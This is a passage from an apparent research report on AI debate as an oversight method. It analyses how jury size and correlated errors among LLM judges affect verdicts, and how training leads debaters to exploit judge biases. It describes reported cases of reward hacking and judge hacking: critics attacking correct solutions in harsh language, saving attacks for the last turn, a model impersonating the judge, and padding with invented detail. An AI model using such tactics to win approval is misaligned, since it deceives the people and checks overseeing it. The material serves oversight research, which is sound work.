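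If both explanations are partly right, a shared misconception makes the truth less likely to win in two ways. In the summer debate, with d = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the truth wins 55% of the time. If Alice also believes that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes summer, and so argues less well for the tilted axis, d might fall to 0.4, and the truth would then win only 45% of the time. If the debaters choose their own answers, neither is likely to propose the tilted axis.

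None of these studies varies whether the judge and the debaters share a misconception. The closest evidence is a finding by Kenton et al. (2024), cited in Carro et al. (2026), that debate can lower accuracy when the judge is the same model as the debaters. Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could the judge having nothing to learn from debaters who know no more than it does. The questions in Carro et al. were not well suited to separating these explanations, because the commercial models, when given no assigned belief, chose the true statement 84–93% of the time before reading any arguments. The questions that those judges and Claude Opus 4.5 both get wrong would make a better test.

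## Does adding more judges remove the errors?

In most experiments so far, a single judge gave each verdict, so one misconception could decide a debate. Developers could instead ask several judges and follow the majority. Whether this helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote does

The classic argument for juries comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose seven judges vote independently, and each picks the true answer with probability p. The majority is right if at least four of them are, which happens with probability

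35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷.

If seven judges err independently, their majority is right 71% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 29% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Adding more judges raises the majority's accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second. Voting therefore removes random noise, but it makes the verdict more likely to be wrong when most judges share an error.

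The steady and patchy judges from the earlier example are both right 80% of the time on average. A majority vote of seven steady judges is right 97% of the time. Seven patchy judges who are weak on the same fifth of questions reach only 81%, because on those questions majority voting lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 20% to 3%.

The effect on debaters also depends on how votes become rewards. Kenton and colleagues reward the fraction of votes won, so adding more judges of the same kind makes the reward less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. If the reward instead goes to whoever wins the majority, adding such judges raises the expected reward of the debater they already favor and lowers the other's. Under either rule, a lie that raises a debater's expected reward with one judge still raises it with seven judges of the same kind.

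### Counting judges whose errors overlap

Condorcet's calculation assumes that judges err independently. The error correlation ρ measures how far they depart from this assumption. If each wrong verdict is scored 1 and each right verdict 0, ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores across questions, averaged over all pairs of judges. It is 0 if judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions.

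If a single score has variance v, the average of K scores has variance

(v/K) · (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

A panel of K judges with correlation ρ has the same variance as a smaller panel of K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. This is the effective number of judges, and the same formula gave 1.7 for Xin's eight verdicts. Seven judges with ρ = 0.95 count as 7 ÷ 6.7, or about one. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel.

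Judges can have correlated errors without influencing one another. The seven patchy judges err independently on any given question, but they are all weak on the same fifth of the questions. Across all questions, their errors therefore have a correlation of ρ = 0.56, which makes the seven equivalent to 1.6 independent judges.

But a positive ρ doesn't prove that a panel favours any false answer. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time on an easy half of the questions and 65% on a hard half. The shared difficulty gives ρ = 0.14, yet voting helps on both halves. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also caution that the effective number describes the loss of independent information but does not predict the majority's accuracy.

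### Asking one model again

The simplest jury is a single model that judges the same case several times, with some randomness in its output. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested such juries on LLMBar. Errors on repeated judgments had correlations of 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Independent errors would have lowered the five-vote figure to 43%, since a single vote was right less than half the time.

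Giving each question its own probability of a correct verdict predicted the juries' accuracy better, to within two percentage points. With ρ near 0.95, most of those probabilities must be close to 0 or 1, so the model nearly always repeats its verdict when it rereads a question. If the judge used by Kenton's group were that consistent, its eight votes would provide little more information than one.

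### Panels of different models

Judges built on different models can still make the same mistakes, which limits how many errors adding judges removes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The panel's best member, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% alone. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, the panel did beat its average member, and finding the best member requires an answer key.

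All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli controlled for difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, but this explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% when difficulty was graded more finely. On these items, 51% of the models' wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of items overall. A shared bias towards one answer acts like the pull c in the log-odds model, and no amount of voting among these models would remove it.

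Hossain's team tested judges on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They compared small open models with three of the strongest commercial ones: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two audits. The tasks differ, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
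|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five readings by Qwen3-1.7B** | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 | 46% | 48% |
| **Nine models from seven developers** | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72% |
| **Five small open models** | Hossain and colleagues | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 71% |
| **Three strong commercial models** | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93% |
| **Six commercial and five small models** | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 92% |

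Although the strong models' errors are highly correlated, two of these models are both wrong on only about 5% of pairs by the figures in the table, compared with 16% for two of the small models. But when one strong model errs, another errs too about 60% of the time, so a second opinion catches fewer than half of the mistakes.

Combining strong and weak models gave the most independent errors, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a commercial model and a small one. But independent errors are of limited use if they come from judges who are wrong far more often. On RewardBench, the mixed panel scored slightly below the three strong models, at 91.5% against 93.3%. On a collection of safety judgments, where the strong models had a much smaller lead, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

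Other sources of variety help less reliably. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer made only slightly more similar errors than models from different developers (0.44 against 0.39). *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a wider gap (0.53 against 0.34). Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but together they still outperformed each one alone. Changing the prompt adds little. Hossain's team found that errors on RewardBench were as correlated across two prompt styles as within one.

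Even adding a different kind of judge may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two classifiers that give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. When the classifier Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of this agreement may have arisen because the models read the grading instructions more strictly than the human raters did, rather than because they made the same mistake about the facts.

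People seem to err more independently. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as 4 to 6 independent judges. But in that test the human majority also defined the correct answers, so a misconception held by most people could never count as an error. The estimate therefore can't show how well a human jury would handle the summer debate.

### Panels that judge debates

Carro and colleagues tested juries on actual debates. For the human results, people read and judged a debate individually, and the researchers then grouped those who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = 0.028).

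This 19-point gain looks much larger than the gain among all 324 people from whom the team drew the juries, whose individual accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Voting probably accounts for much of the difference, because a majority vote lowers accuracy when it is below 50% and raises it when it is above 50%. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach 63% by majority, almost exactly what the juries scored.

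The jurors' prior beliefs still affected the verdict. When most of a jury held the true general belief about the topic, its majority was right 83% of the time after the debate. When most held the false one, the debate raised the majority's accuracy from 19% to 42%, so the false answer still won more often.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether weighting votes by confidence and letting raters discuss the debate before voting would reduce systematic errors. In Carro's study, weighting by confidence raised the juries' final accuracy to 65.3%, or two more correct juries out of 72. In separate groups that discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, accuracy stayed at about 62–63%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

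Juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, deciding by majority vote, went from 50.5% accuracy before the debate to 53.8% after it, which was not a significant gain. Juries of seven reached 56.3%, not significantly better than three. But the design limited what voting could achieve, because Carro's team gave each copy a true or a false general belief, and in half of the juries one more copy held the false belief than the true one. If every copy had simply followed its assigned belief, accuracy would have been exactly 50% for a jury of any size.

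When the copies discussed the debate, they tended to conform. When they didn't have to agree, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When they had to reach a consensus, 54% of the minority changed their answer and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In juries of seven, minority judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it 8.6% of the time. False answers may have been more persuasive, or the copies may have held on to false beliefs more firmly, perhaps because of how the prompts described them.

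Discussion worked better in juries drawn from five different models. In seven-member juries, individual accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during discussion (p = 0.006), and judges with false beliefs now gave way more often when outnumbered. But Carro's team also gave these judges different demographic personas, and the judges followed their assigned false beliefs less closely to begin with. The benefit may come from models still using their own knowledge rather than from variety itself. The team did not test voting without discussion in mixed juries.

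In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models checked solutions against reference answers. Three-model juries added only 0.06 points to an accuracy of nearly 90%, and discussion between judges lowered accuracy in every configuration. Mixing models is therefore not enough to make discussion useful on every task.

### Juries against debaters who adapt

These panels all judged material that nobody had optimised against them. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider the harder case, where an adversary does. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that systematic judge errors can let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. They also predict that if most jurors share a bias, majority voting will preserve it and a larger jury won't help. They think a jury has to withstand the worst claims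 an adversary can find, not just average ones. They leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how to make a jury diverse, and whether jurors should deliberate or include both people and models.

In the earlier example, debaters could steer a dispute towards any of 100 small questions, and a single judge who erred on 1% of such questions gave them at least one error to exploit in 63% of disputes. If seven judges each err on their own unrelated 1%, the majority is wrong so rarely that only about one dispute in 30,000 contains an exploitable error. But if most of the jury shares a mistake on one question in a thousand, 10% of disputes contain one. A diverse jury can therefore remove most of the errors and still leave enough for debaters to find.

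When a bias varies among people, the effect of adding jurors depends on the population they come from. In the earlier case, the truth signal was 0.8 and beliefs had a strength of 1.5. If half the population holds the misconception and half holds the opposite belief, a random judge picks the truth 62% of the time and a majority of seven picks it 75% of the time, because the jurors' truth-correlated errors largely cancel. If 90% hold the misconception, a single judge picks the truth 39% of the time and a majority of seven picks it only 27% of the time. The jury then also makes lying easier to learn. By the earlier formula, debaters need about 19 majority verdicts to detect that lying wins more often, compared with 82 verdicts from single judges.

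A dishonest debater can win without persuading every judge. Suppose seven judges are each independently right 80% of the time, until a debater finds an argument that always wins over three of them. The correct answer then wins only if all four other judges vote for it, so its chance of winning drops from 97% to 41%. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group like this, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. Giving more weight to verdicts supported by judges outside the vulnerable group worked better in that case, while discounting agreement between similar judges worked better when most of the panel shared the errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted answers to choose the rule. Developers would have to repeat that check if the debaters keep learning, because the vulnerable group could change.

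A unanimous verdict might be a sign that the judges were manipulated, but easy questions also produce unanimous verdicts. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies courts that someone has captured, either by forcing every judge to agree or by packing the bench with just enough votes. The best defence against forced agreement is to treat consensus as a sign of capture and refuse to convict on it. An argument that exploits a weakness common to all jurors would also produce a unanimous verdict. However, Kohli's nine models were right on 91% of the items on which they all agreed and on 63% of the rest, so ignoring unanimous verdicts would have discarded the most reliable third of the panel's verdicts.

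## How can training turn a harmless bias into one that favours falsehood?

A judge's harmless preference, such as one for long speeches, can come to favour false answers even if the judge never changes, because training changes how debaters exploit it. This can happen in four ways.

### When invented detail is cheaper than the truth

Suppose the truth signal is d = 0.8, and each extra word in the longer speech adds 0.01 to that side's log-odds of winning. When the speeches are equally long, the honest debater wins 69% of the time. If the liar writes 80 more words, the bias subtracts 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 from the honest debater's log-odds, which erases the advantage. With 120 extra words from the liar, the honest debater wins only 40% of the time, and with 200, 23%.

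Alice, the honest debater, could restore the balance by writing as much as Bob, but only until she runs out of relevant facts about the tilt of the Earth's axis. Bob can keep inventing details about ocean currents.

Through training, even a slight preference in the judge can come to favour falsehood. If ten extra words raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.5% and carry no penalty, a debater's best strategy is to add them in every debate. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which examines what models inherit from a judge that rewards them, describes such changes as an amplification, because a slight preference in the judge becomes a rule in the trained model.

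According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), trained models become wordier because longer responses score higher whether or not they are more accurate. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than those of models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. A judge's bias towards length would become harmful if wrong answers lengthened faster than right ones, but neither result shows this.

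An experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closer to testing this. In their story debates, a program checked any quotations against the text. When the researchers removed the quotations, leaving only free argument, the judge became less accurate because debaters could lie more easily. The judge was much more accurate when given only the quotations than when given both quotations and argument. The free argument, which nobody could check, therefore helped the false side more than the true one.

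### When a role always argues for the same verdict

In a debate between two answers, emphatic language helps a debater whichever answer they defend. But when a critic's fixed role is to argue against a solution, the critic's emphatic language always counts against that solution, even if it is correct.

This happened in a concurrent experiment, discussed by Kenton and colleagues, that trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the four-turn version, where the critic spoke last, it also learned to call the solution correct at first and then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's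 verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. With the Qwen model itself as the judge, the same change was slower and less extreme.

Yet the proposer's accuracy on new problems kept rising. This fits the earlier point that a harsh judge can still reward correct solutions more than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these rates to 30% and 5%. If 80 out of 100 solutions are correct, the share of right verdicts falls from 78% to 43%, but a correct solution is now six times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

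The training method also helped because, like GRPO, it compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Harshness that lowered all their rewards equally therefore made no difference. In this example, the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 0.50 to 0.25 but stays positive.

Elasky and colleagues give another reason why wrongful rejections may do less damage. Rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

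The rise in accuracy is still weak evidence that such debates are safe to train on. The published curves come from a single random seed. Kenton's team also point out that Qwen could already solve most of these problems and was handicapped by a limit on the length of its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to fit a solution into that limit.

Whether a dishonest critic matters depends on which outputs developers keep. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the proposer's first answer, and compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the proposer learns to answer correctly. But the same model plays both roles, so it also practises making false accusations. Neither experiment tested whether this habit spreads to other tasks.

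### When debaters choose what to argue about

A judge can also become unreliable because debaters change the questions it is asked, which is why Irving distinguishes ordinary questions from those that trained debaters bring. If debaters learn to make 60% of their disputes depend on the 1% of ordinary questions that a judge gets wrong, its measured error rate on ordinary questions will still be 1%.

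Irving's remedy lets Bob overwrite the judge's answers on a small share of questions, so that Alice needs an argument that survives those errors. In his post for UK AISI, he suggests using a frozen copy of Bob to decide which answers to overwrite, and checking on a sample of ordinary questions that the copy doesn't object too often. The copy would have to anticipate a lot before the debate begins. In a comment, Wei Dai added that the questions relevant to one dispute may be so small a share of all questions that Bob could overwrite them all, and then an honest Alice would lose too.

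Some debaters exploit a judge's weaknesses without being trained to. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which tested debates between people, the dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition in 29% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. In two others, it focused an inattentive judge on only part of the question.

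Training can reinforce a tactic even when it rarely wins. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but the critic's reward was the fraction of votes against the solution, so one or two votes were enough to reinforce the quibbling.

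Errors can also become concentrated in a judge's blind spots without anyone steering the discussion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect this when people review safety research written by AI. Training the AI for the reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they notice, so most of those left are the ones they are least likely to catch. Kovařík and Carey add that debaters might try to bribe or threaten a judge, which could work even if they couldn't carry out their promises or threats, as long as the judge believed them.

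### When both sides use the same trick

If emphatic language wins votes, each debater does better by using it whatever the other does, so both will learn to use it. The two effects cancel in the log-odds sum, so neither answer gains. But speeches have limited space, and emphasis can take space from evidence. If this lowers the truth signal from 0.8 to 0.2, the truth's chance of winning drops from 69% to 55%, and the earlier formula gives a rise from about 28 to 400 in the number of debates needed to detect its advantage.

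A weaker truth signal also makes other biases more dangerous. Suppose the judge has a misconception that pulls towards the false answer by c = 0.3. If the truth signal d falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the truth goes from winning 62% of the time to winning 48%, so a previously harmless misconception now makes lying the better strategy.

Mutual exploitation doesn't always do this much damage. In one experiment, Kenton's team weakened the judge and gave the proposer a closing reply. Both sides used bold type and capital letters, and the proposer also accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate than in debates without the reply, and the judge focused more on the mathematics. The information in the reply seems to have helped the judge more than these tactics hurt it.

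### What happened with a frozen Gemini judge

Kenton and colleagues compared training with and without a critic on competition-style mathematics problems. They did not train the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which decided only whether the final answer was right. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The larger model they trained started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

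An answer key let the researchers measure the judge's reliability, but it played no part in training with the judge. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The numerator equals the number of right solutions, times the number of wrong ones, times the gap between their acceptance rates. The coefficient is therefore positive exactly when the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones.

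For example, suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. The correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the solutions' correctness is 0.52. If training leads the judge to accept 68 right solutions and 26 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.20, although the share of correct verdicts only falls from 80% to 72%.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
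|---|---|---|
| **One model, rewarded by the judge** | 72.6% | Fell |
| **Debate with a critic, rewarded by the judge** | 74.7% | Stayed about level |
| **One model, rewarded by the answer key** | 77.3% | Stayed about level |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the single model's. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

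The difference after the peak matters more than the two percentage points at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and would probably train the single model for too long. The single model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC declined. In debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

The single model impersonated the judge or the absent critic in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Equal leniency towards every solution would only have weakened the model's incentive to be right. The fall in accuracy therefore suggests that wrong solutions benefited more, or that the model found kinds of wrong solution that passed as easily as right ones.

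Part of debate's stability could come from slower learning. The team used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so the model had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. But slower learning probably doesn't explain all of it. When they matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, and accuracy held up after that.

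Debate produced these results only with a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary experiments without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to seeing the solution before attacking it, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. They expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

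Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A further experiment suggests why models learn truth-independent tricks so readily. When Kenton's group used only a fifth of the training problems, the model that learned from the answer key did noticeably worse on new ones. Models that learned from the judge had a much smaller gap between their rewards on old and new problems, so learning to persuade the judge carried over more easily than learning mathematics. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a model can exploit a judge's preference for confident wording on every problem, but a method for counting the paths through a grid helps on only a few.

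### When persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

Two earlier studies found that training or selecting debaters to win made judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several versions of an argument and another model picks the one most likely to convince a judge. They held a tournament between 20 debaters built with this and similar methods. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters who won more often. When copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if that model was more persuasive.

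Consultants had the opposite effect. Selection increased their persuasiveness more when they defended the wrong answer, and judges became less accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues found a similar benefit from training. Their debater, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, won 31% of debates against other versions of itself before training and 67% after, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The trained debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the text, while the trained consultant quoted less and repeated itself more.

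The team argue that if a superficial tactic, such as repetition, is equally persuasive for true and false claims, learning it shouldn't make a judge more accurate. In the log-odds model, such a tactic adds the same amount to both sides and leaves d unchanged. The rise in accuracy therefore suggests that the debaters learned something that increased d, such as using more evidence. What they learned also worked on a judge they hadn't trained with. Their win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

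Several features of these experiments blocked the routes described above. Both teams assigned the sides, so no persuasive style became tied to one verdict. A program marked which quotations were genuine, which made invented evidence less useful. Khan's team capped the length of arguments after finding that debaters told to write 200 or 300 words beat those told to write 100. Neither team optimised the debaters as intensively as Kenton's. Arnesen's group ran two rounds of training and penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point.

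The results are therefore compatible with those of 2026. Persuasive debaters can help a judge when showing evidence is the easiest way to persuade it, but they become dangerous when exploiting a bias is easier.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Because full training is expensive, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), working with the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated it with best-of-N selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model then used the debate about each solution to estimate the probability that the solution was correct.

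Best-of-n selection draws n solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If a solution ranks kth from the bottom out of N, the chance of selecting it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw beats it, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. Applied in reverse to the critiques, the same formula selects those that lower the judge's score the most. Increasing n shows where training would probably lead, without changing the model.

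On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge alone preferred raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. When a critique was added, selection raised accuracy instead, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. On visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, and rebuttals also helped. On proofs in the formal language Lean, critiques helped but rebuttals lowered accuracy, and giving the proposer more thinking time worked better than debate.

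Choosing the strongest critiques instead of average ones made no measurable difference overall. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that extra critiques helped mainly when he or she averaged the judge's scores over them, and that picking the most damaging critique added little. This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. In their preliminary trials, training with a frozen critic did no better than training without one.

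The disagreement could arise because training can produce a trick that works on every question, whereas best-of-N selection handles each question separately. A frozen critic couldn't adapt to such a trick. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also covers only 28 questions, and its researchers say that small benefits from stronger critics would have been hard to detect.

One of their examples shows that even a useful critique can persuade for the wrong reason. A problem asked how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposed formula was wrong. In the simplest case, with two arms, it gives 6 steps instead of 5. A weak critique miscalculated the answer as 6, which made the formula look right in this case, and left the solution with a 59% chance of winning. The strongest critique also contained a miscalculation, but its answer of 4 contradicted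 the formula and reduced the solution's chance of winning to zero.

### Remedies tried during training

Word limits have worked best so far. In the padding example, a cap of 150 words would keep the honest speech ahead as long as it had more than 70. But a cap can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, and it doesn't cover other features, such as the bold type and capitals that Kenton's critic started using. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to get high scores from a small Qwen judge by writing long, repetitive replies. After the researchers added a reward term based on length, the model learned other ways to exploit the judge.

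A stronger judge may be harder to exploit. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the model had never trained with Claude as its judge, so it had no chance to learn Claude's weaknesses. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem if they share the weakness. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, training turned a doubt shared by the judges into a refusal by the model, even with a jury.

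Extra rounds have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues found that a closing reply from the proposer raised their weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the standard judge in ordinary debate, but the reply did not help the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference, although their debates involved no training. Khan and colleagues found that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became less accurate after more than two rounds. Their extra rounds gave both sides another speech, so the liar also had more opportunity to persuade.

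Kenton's team tried two changes without a critic, and both worsened the results. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up the hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterwards, perhaps because the model spent effort on formatting instead of mathematics.

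Instructions had little lasting effect. One critic was told to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, and another was told to make the strongest possible case against the solution, but after training both behaved the same way. The reward also led proposers told to give wrong answers to eventually ignore that instruction and become about as accurate as the others.

Kenton's group also tried changing the critic's reward. Using the answer key, they trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. Another critic, rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

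## How can one measure whether errors depend on which answer is true?

Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, so they could see that their judge was becoming less reliable. But an answer key doesn't show why a judge errs. If a judge picks the false answer in 30% of debates, the cause could be random slips, a preference for long speeches or a misconception, and debaters would respond differently to each. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to vary which answer is true independently of the suspected feature.

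### Crossing truth with length and order

Suppose the suspected feature is length. For each question, the experimenter writes a short and a long speech for the true answer, and does the same for the false one. These speeches make four pairings, and showing each pairing in both orders gives eight versions of the debate. Since every question appears in all eight, a difference between versions can't come from some questions being easier than others. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, speaking order never changed within a story, so differences between stories could be mistaken for an effect of order.

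The invented results below come from 40 questions, with five readings of each version, so each percentage covers 200 verdicts.

| Speeches | Accuracy, true side first | Accuracy, true side second | Midpoint in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both short** | 78.5% | 57.5% | 0.80 |
| **Only the true side's is long** | 84.5% | 67% | 1.20 |
| **Only the false side's is long** | 62% | 38% | 0.00 |
| **Both long** | 71% | 47.5% | 0.40 |

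A logistic model for these verdicts is

log-odds of picking the true side = m + b·s + λ_T·x_T − λ_F·x_F.

As before, b is the order bias, and s is +1 if the true side speaks first and −1 if it speaks second. The variable x_T is 1 if the true side's speech is long and 0 if it is short, and x_F is defined the same way for the false side. The constant m is the judge's leaning towards the truth when both speeches are short, which is the truth signal minus any pull (d − c). The coefficient λ_T measures how much length helps a true speech, and λ_F measures how much it helps a false one. Their difference, λ_F − λ_T, is the interaction between truth and length. The length bias is truth-independent if this difference is zero, and length helps false answers more if it is positive.

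Simple arithmetic gives the same result here as estimating all the coefficients together with statistical software. In the first row, the two accuracies are 1.30 and 0.30 in log-odds. Half their difference is b = 0.5, and their midpoint is m = 0.80. The second row's midpoint is 0.40 higher, so λ_T = 0.40. The third row's is 0.80 lower, so λ_F = 0.80. As a check, the model predicts a last-row midpoint of 0.80 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0.40, which matches the table.

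Length therefore helps a false speech twice as much as a true one. Giving both sides the same length doesn't remove this bias. When both speeches are long, the truth wins 59% of the time on average, compared with 68% when both are short. An experimenter who measured only how far verdicts moved towards the longer speech would get the average of 0.40 and 0.80 and miss the difference. Liu and colleagues' model has a single coefficient for the rewritten speeches, so it estimates this kind of average.

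Speaking order is harder to test because there are only two arrangements. In an earlier example, a judge had no preference for either speaking position, but moved by 2.0 towards the liar when the liar spoke last and the lie went unanswered. Fitting the model to those verdicts would give m = −0.2 and b = −1.0, the same values as for a judge who favours the last speaker and leans slightly towards the false answer. Telling the two explanations apart requires the earlier test of swapping finished speeches.

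The 1,600 verdicts in the example concern only 40 questions, and length may matter more on some questions than on others, so the verdicts may not be independent. If they were, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.16, and an interaction of 0.40 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But if the interaction varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1.5, its standard error would be at least 1.5 ÷ √40 = 0.24, however often the judge reread the debates. Adding questions would lower this minimum.

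The result also depends on who writes the long speeches. Padding both sides with the same kind of filler tests how the judge responds to length. Letting trained debaters lengthen their own speeches also tests whether it is easier to make up support for a false answer than to find support for a true one, and the resulting speeches are closer to what training would reward.

For a verifier who accepts or rejects one solution, the model is

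log-odds of accepting = a + g·t + f·x + i·t·x,

where t is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and x is 1 if the solution has the feature. Here a describes the verifier's leniency towards plain wrong solutions, g is the advantage of being correct, and f is how much the feature helps a wrong solution. The interaction i is the extra help it gives a correct one, so a negative i means that the feature favours mistakes.

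### Noise or a stable lean

The steady and patchy judges from earlier had the same average accuracy, but debaters would lie to the patchy one on its weak questions. One can tell such judges apart by having them read each debate several times.

Let p be the overall share of right verdicts, n the number of readings per question, and V the variance between questions in the share of right verdicts. The variance that comes from stable differences between questions is approximately

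τ² = (nV − p(1 − p)) / (n − 1).

With ten readings and p = 0.6, noise alone would give V = 0.024. If V is actually 0.10, then τ² is 0.084, so the judge's chance of being right varies between questions with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Such a judge probably favours the false answer on quite a few questions. The experimenter then has to compare the two speaking orders, because a preference that reverses when the speeches are swapped is an order bias.

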